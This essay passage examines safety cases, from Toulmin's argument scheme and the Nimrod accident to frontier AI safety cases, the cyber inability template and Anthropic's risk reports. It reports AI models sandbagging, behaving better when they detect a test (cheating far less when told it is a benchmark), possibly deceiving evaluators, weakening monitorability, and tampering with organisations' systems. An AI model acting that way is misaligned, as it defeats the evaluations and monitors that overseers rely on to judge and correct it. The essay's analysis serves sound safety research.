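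Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that these methods try to do too much at once. They would check the logic and deal with the defeaters before calculating confidence. The first example would never reach the calculation, because nobody could accept a hazard list as true with 0.1% confidence. They have also stopped recommending multiplication for general use, because it always gives very low figures and almost ignores how the argument works. Their new method depends on why a step has several supporting claims. Confidence can rise if testing and code analysis address the same worry in different ways, while the method can average the claims if each covers a separate part of the problem.

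This reply handles the extreme examples better than moderate ones. If 20 claims have 95% confidence and one has 70%, a plain average is still about 94%, and reviewers might well have accepted the weak claim as true. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to notice the weak claim by looking at the individual figures. That is sensible, but the overall number then contributes little to the assessment. The reply also doesn't include the evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for, that different assessors reach similar figures and that systems with higher figures have fewer accidents.

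### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel ignited by an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the official review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

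In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009), the lawyer who led it, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers". The review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that careful work would have exposed the fire risks from the hot-air duct and an in-flight refuelling modification, and that the crew's deaths were avoidable.

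In Toulmin's terms, the argument for the Nimrod's safety failed because its data were false. It is reasonable to infer that an aircraft is acceptably safe if its engineers have found and dealt with every serious hazard, but the Nimrod's engineers had not done so. The review also found that BAE "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazard", in words quoted by The Independent, and that the ministry bore substantial responsibility.

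The people involved in the written case widely shared an unwritten assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The warrant is that a long record without such an accident shows that an aircraft is safe. But an aircraft with a rare and deadly fault could easily have the same record. Bloomfield and Rushby's test for evidence is designed to catch this kind of mistake, but someone has to be willing to apply it.

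Rushby's method is meant for people who want to find the faults in their case, and the Nimrod shows that a regulator cannot take this for granted. A deductive case for the Nimrod would have needed an explicit claim that the hazard list was complete, but people who already believed the aircraft was safe might have signed it. Rushby sets the Nimrod aside, saying he assumes enough management discipline to prevent "this level of malpractice".

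### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format itself encourages this kind of failure. According to Hawkins, she says that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence for that conclusion and ignore evidence against it. They often write the case after finishing the design, when it is too late to change much and there is pressure to show that the system is safe. The resulting document can satisfy a requirement without affecting anything else.

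Hawkins accepts that these problems are common but blames how people write safety cases rather than the idea of a safety case. He proposes the method described earlier, in which developers look for challenges at every level of the argument and treat the top claim as something to investigate. Independent reviewers examine the case later, possibly several times. His insulin pump example shows how to follow the method, but not whether following it makes people less biased.

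Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Goodenough and colleagues went further and proposed building the argument out of defeaters and explaining how the engineers had countered each one. Rushby partly sympathizes, but notes that the most searching objections concern how a system is supposed to achieve safety. Reviewers cannot raise these objections until somebody has set out a positive argument.

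Most of these remedies leave the search for faults largely to people who want the system approved. Countercases and outside reviewers are better protection, but they can also fail. The Nimrod's safety case was flawed despite an independent adviser, and Greenwell's reviewers each missed fallacies that the other found. Rushby worries most that hardly anyone beyond the developers and the regulator may ever examine a case written for a single system. He therefore recommends building most cases from templates that a whole industry has reviewed, which would give up some of the freedom that made safety cases attractive.

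### Evidence that safety cases work

Reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% after safety cases became compulsory, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to safety cases. The reforms that followed Piper Alpha also gave the industry a new regulator, and equipment and working practices were changing at the same time. The rules applied to every installation, so there was no comparable group without safety cases. Reportable accidents also include many ordinary injuries at work, whereas safety cases are mainly meant to prevent fires, explosions and other disasters, which are too rare to show a clear trend.

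Safety has improved greatly without safety cases. Rushby cites figures showing that boiler explosions in Britain killed 636 people in the ten years from 1866 and 185 in the ten years from 1886, a fall of 71%. An 1899 assessment credited better design, operation and technology. In civil aviation, software guidelines require no explicit safety argument, yet Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements. These examples make the offshore figures hard to interpret, but they don't show that safety cases are useless, especially for new technology with no such record.

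An experiment could isolate the effect of a structured argument. Leonard Adelman and colleagues tested whether Toulmin's scheme helped people judge the soundness of arguments in two invented magazine articles. The results were inconclusive, and the researchers advised caution about the claimed value of tools based on the scheme. Judging a magazine article is also very different from reviewing a safety case with thousands of pieces of evidence.

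Researchers at the University of York have found that studies evaluating safety cases are very scarce. Graydon and Holloway suggest a study comparing the confidence assessors had in past systems with the accidents those systems later suffered. Collecting the data would take a long time because accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety arguments confidential.

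## Safety cases for advanced AI and the criticisms of them

Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, have a much shorter track record than aircraft or reactors, and nobody wants to wait for catastrophes to find out how often these systems cause them. In 2024 several groups of researchers proposed using safety cases to decide whether to deploy such systems. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework that much of the later work builds on.

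Their top claim is that a deployment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. "Unlikely" means that the probability of a catastrophe over a fixed period is below an agreed threshold, for example 0.1%.

Developers first describe everything they want to deploy, including the models, other software and the people who run it. They then replace "catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company's servers. They justify their assumptions about the setting, for instance that customers will obey the terms of service. Next they divide the system into subsystems, such as an AI agent together with the classifier that monitors it. They argue that no subsystem is likely to cause one of the listed outcomes by itself, and finally that the subsystems are unlikely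 to cause one together.

Clymer and colleagues draw the resulting argument in GSN. They modelled the procedure on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work through the ways each part of a system could fail. Their visible link to Toulmin is therefore GSN, which took only part of his scheme. In place of the missing qualifier, they allow developers to assign a probability to each claim and combine these into an overall estimate, which runs into the problems Graydon and Holloway found with such calculations.

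### Four kinds of argument

In an inability argument, the claim is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. In a control argument, the claim is that the system might be capable of harm, but monitoring and other restrictions would prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the claim is that the system could cause harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend. A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisers, at least as credible as human experts, that the system is safe.

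Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as AI became more capable. They also rated sixteen examples for practicality, maximum strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

In Toulmin's terms, the four kinds of argument need different warrants. The warrant for an inability argument is that if a system could not do something in a demanding test, it cannot do it in the world. The warrant for a trustworthiness argument is that a system will keep behaving as it did in tests. This second warrant is harder to back, because a system that is able to cause harm may behave well in a test for reasons that do not apply elsewhere.

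### The cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument in detail. It came from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), who chose CAE because they found its diagrams simpler than GSN's. They use side claims to state what each step assumes.

They start from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to one. They then divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones.

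For conventional attacks, developers write *risk models* that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" looks for software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developers must show that the AI system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above.

Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference needs its own backing for AI systems, which often fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. It is plausible for people, who usually learn basic skills first.

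The developers next choose *proxy tasks*, which they can test directly and which should indicate the ability they care about. In this case, the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver uses hacking skills to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests the ability to find vulnerabilities, for instance by identifying the file that contains a flaw, and another tests the ability to exploit them. To interpret the scores, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform without AI. Experiments with people are the best way to find out, although volunteers may lack the motivation of real attackers.

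Finally, the evaluators run the tests and show that a low score reflects low ability. They improve the prompts, give the model tools and fine-tune it on solved examples until more effort brings little improvement. They also have to rule out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

Suppose that a model attempts 100 vulnerability-finding tasks, sampled at random from a large pool, and solves none. The step from this result to the risk model has these parts:

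| Toulmin's part | In the cyber argument |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to an apprentice's level at finding vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. |
| Data | The model solved none of the 100 tasks. |
| Warrant | A model that fails at such tasks cannot give that much help in a real attack. |
| Backing | Experiments with people of known skill, and experts' judgement of how well the tasks predict success in real attacks. |
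| Qualifier | The template has none; "presumably" would fit. |
| Rebuttal | The evaluators chose tasks that suit the model badly or failed to bring out its full ability, or the model was sandbagging. |

The result puts the model's success rate on tasks from the pool below about 3% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation used earlier for the reactor trip system. A model that solved 3% of them would fail 100 in a row less than 5% of the time. But if the true rate were just under 3%, an attacker who gave the model another 100 such tasks would still have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require the model to fail about 3,000 tasks in a row.

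A larger sample improves the estimate only for tasks in the pool. If real attacks depend on a skill the exercises leave out, such as navigating a large and unfamiliar network, thousands more failures on those exercises would not show whether the AI has that skill. Only the warrant connects the score to real attacks, and statistics from the test cannot support the warrant.

Goemans and colleagues deal with this openly by making the adequacy of the tasks a separate claim with its own evidence and by listing defeaters, including commercial pressure to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Their template separates the backing from the warrant, which Bishop and colleagues had merged, and includes something close to Toulmin's rebuttals. It still has no qualifier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are binary, so a claim with enough evidence counts as true, and suggest that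 later researchers try assigning probabilities.

### Test awareness as a rebuttal

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. To sandbag, a model would need, among other things, to recognise a test, and newer models are better at this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a particularly fine example" of this trend.

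Alignment evaluations examine how a model tends to behave, and developers use them mainly in trustworthiness arguments. Suppose a model behaves well in every test, and its developer concludes that it will behave well in use. The warrant is that the model acts the same way in both settings. The rebuttal is "unless the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result".

If the rebuttal holds, the test records are still accurate, but they no longer support the conclusion. More tests of the same kind would not help. Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence leads to the same result, because passing a test is no evidence of safety if an unsafe model would pass as often as a safe one.

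A model might suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's own audits, which cheema examines, offer some evidence on whether this suspicion affects behaviour. Test awareness scored at least 6 out of 10 in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. Scores that high are meant for cases where the awareness shaped a concrete choice. But cheema finds almost no estimate of how much the choices changed, or whether they changed for the better.

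*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on the related model Claude Fable 5.2, using a task that made cheating easy. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and deliberately chose a prompt change that seemed likely to be revealing. If the effect is general, though, developers' tests will make models look better behaved than they are.

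Test awareness is less of a problem for an inability argument, because the model would also have to hide what it can do. Evaluators can fine-tune it on worked solutions, which should make an ability hard to hide, although Goemans and colleagues warn that this can fail if the solutions are poor. A similar check is harder to find for a trustworthiness argument, because the evidence consists of the model's own choices.

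Control arguments have a related weakness when they depend on monitoring. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Objections from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) comes from the University of York, where GSN began. It criticizes AI researchers for justifying safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, while leaving out much of what engineers in those industries do.

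Their main complaint is that the AI proposals concentrate on deployment. Engineers build a safety case from the start of a project, and an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout its development, not just because it did not crash in tests. Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions, but they include the use of a model inside the company and say developers could adapt the framework to training.

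This objection has become stronger as companies use unreleased models for their own research. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A safety case that developers begin just before release would come too late to address those risks.

Another weakness in the comparison with aircraft is that AI developers lack aerospace engineers' long experience of which design decisions prevent which failures. They can record what data they removed and how they trained a model, but they have much less backing for a warrant linking those decisions to safe behaviour. Evidence from development would add to a safety case, but for now developers would still depend heavily on tests.

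Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards thin and inconsistent. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their definition to catastrophes, and accept that others may write safety cases about harms such as bias. A narrow claim is legitimate as long as readers remember how narrow it is. But the same fault might cause minor failures first and a catastrophe later, so developers have reason to track it before the damage reaches the threshold.

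Goemans and colleagues concede much of the point about completeness, calling uncertainty over whether an analysis is complete "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. The alternative that Feakins and colleagues draw in GSN has the same problem. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but it examines only two hazardous events: deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They present it as an illustration, but to support the top goal, a full version would need a claim that no other hazard matters, which Rushby admits nobody can fully establish.

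Feakins and colleagues object to claim C2.2 in the cyber template, and their objection is more serious than they suggest. The claim is that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Three pieces of evidence support it directly, with no argument linking the evidence to the claim: arrangements for monitoring new threats, a protocol for revising the safety case and a protocol for taking the system offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues say that this leaves out a core element of safety-case notation.

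Goemans and colleagues explain in the text that nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so developers should watch for them and respond. Adding a box for that argument would fix the diagram, but it would also show that the evidence supports a control claim in what is supposed to be an inability argument. Monitoring and shutdown might limit the damage from a new kind of attack, but they are no evidence that the model cannot help anyone invent one.

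Even the control claim is uncertain. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that harm could occur before anyone responds, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If a company has released the weights openly, it cannot take downloaded copies offline.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) defend the early proposals more generally in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They say that their inability sketch only illustrates what a safety case might look like, and do not claim that such a case would be "sufficient or sound", even for near-term systems. This is a fair reply to critics who find gaps in a sketch, but a company could not give the same reply if it used the same structure to justify a release.

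Habli and other York researchers had already proposed an alternative in 2025, the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. It covers the new hazards of a frontier model within a case for the whole system in its context. This would meet the objection that tests of a model in isolation ignore the people and software around it. The part of the case about the model would still need warrants like those in the cyber template.

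Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Leveson's worry about confirmation bias is similar. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case brings together evidence about risk throughout development. This reply describes a good safety case but doesn't address Greenblatt's objection, which is about how setting out to write one affects people's thinking.

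As a partial remedy, Clymer and colleagues propose putting the system "on trial" by reviewing a "risk case" against it alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues respond that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their originators meant them to replace safety cases. This history is a reason to ask what went wrong with the idea, but it does not show that an opposing argument would be useless. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a very similar device, the countercase.

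### What developers and AISI do now

Twenty companies have signed commitments to publish safety policies for frontier AI, which were first made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. These policies set out what a company will do if its models reach certain capabilities, whereas a safety case argues that a particular system is safe. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks.

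Anthropic now publishes arguments that are close to safety cases. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations. *Risk Report: February 2026* was the first published under version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company expected to publish another every three to six months. The reports assess the company's activities as a whole, including models that it runs only internally, which partly answers the objection about deployment.

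The February report combines several kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues described. Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, so for known types of chemical and biological weapons the company relied on safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. For novel weapons, it argued that the model was not yet capable enough to help.

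On the risk of sabotage by the model itself, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous, coherent goals, and that it could not deceive evaluators well enough to invalidate the evidence for this. The trustworthiness argument therefore depends on an inability argument, and it will weaken if models become better at deception. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, AI systems already rival or surpass human experts in a growing number of fields, so developers cannot count on inability arguments for long.

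Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* sets out the argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. Several of these include a qualifier in Toulmin's sense, which GSN and CAE lack. Claim 3, for example, is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it. Such misalignment is "unlikely" according to two of them and only "somewhat unlikely" according to the other two.

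The conclusion is therefore stronger than any of the four claims beneath it. This could be right if the claims provide independent evidence, since several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but not if one mistake could undermine all four, for instance if models hide misalignment from every method Anthropic uses to look for it. The wording alone does not show which is the case. Anthropic does list two relevant rebuttals among the report's limitations: models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and test awareness might be more common.

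Anthropic has also changed a qualifier in response to evidence. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. This is some evidence against the fear that a company will only argue in its own favour.

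Outside reviewers have examined parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Another team had much more non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

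AISI made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its staff have since written several templates and sketches. In October 2026 it said it wanted to develop technical best practice with companies, not impose requirements on them, and that this practice could later inform formal standards. British law requires offshore operators to produce a safety case, whereas Anthropic wrote its own policy and chooses which risks its reports focus on. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds it odd that the company's August report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. Goemans and colleagues had written their template for that risk.
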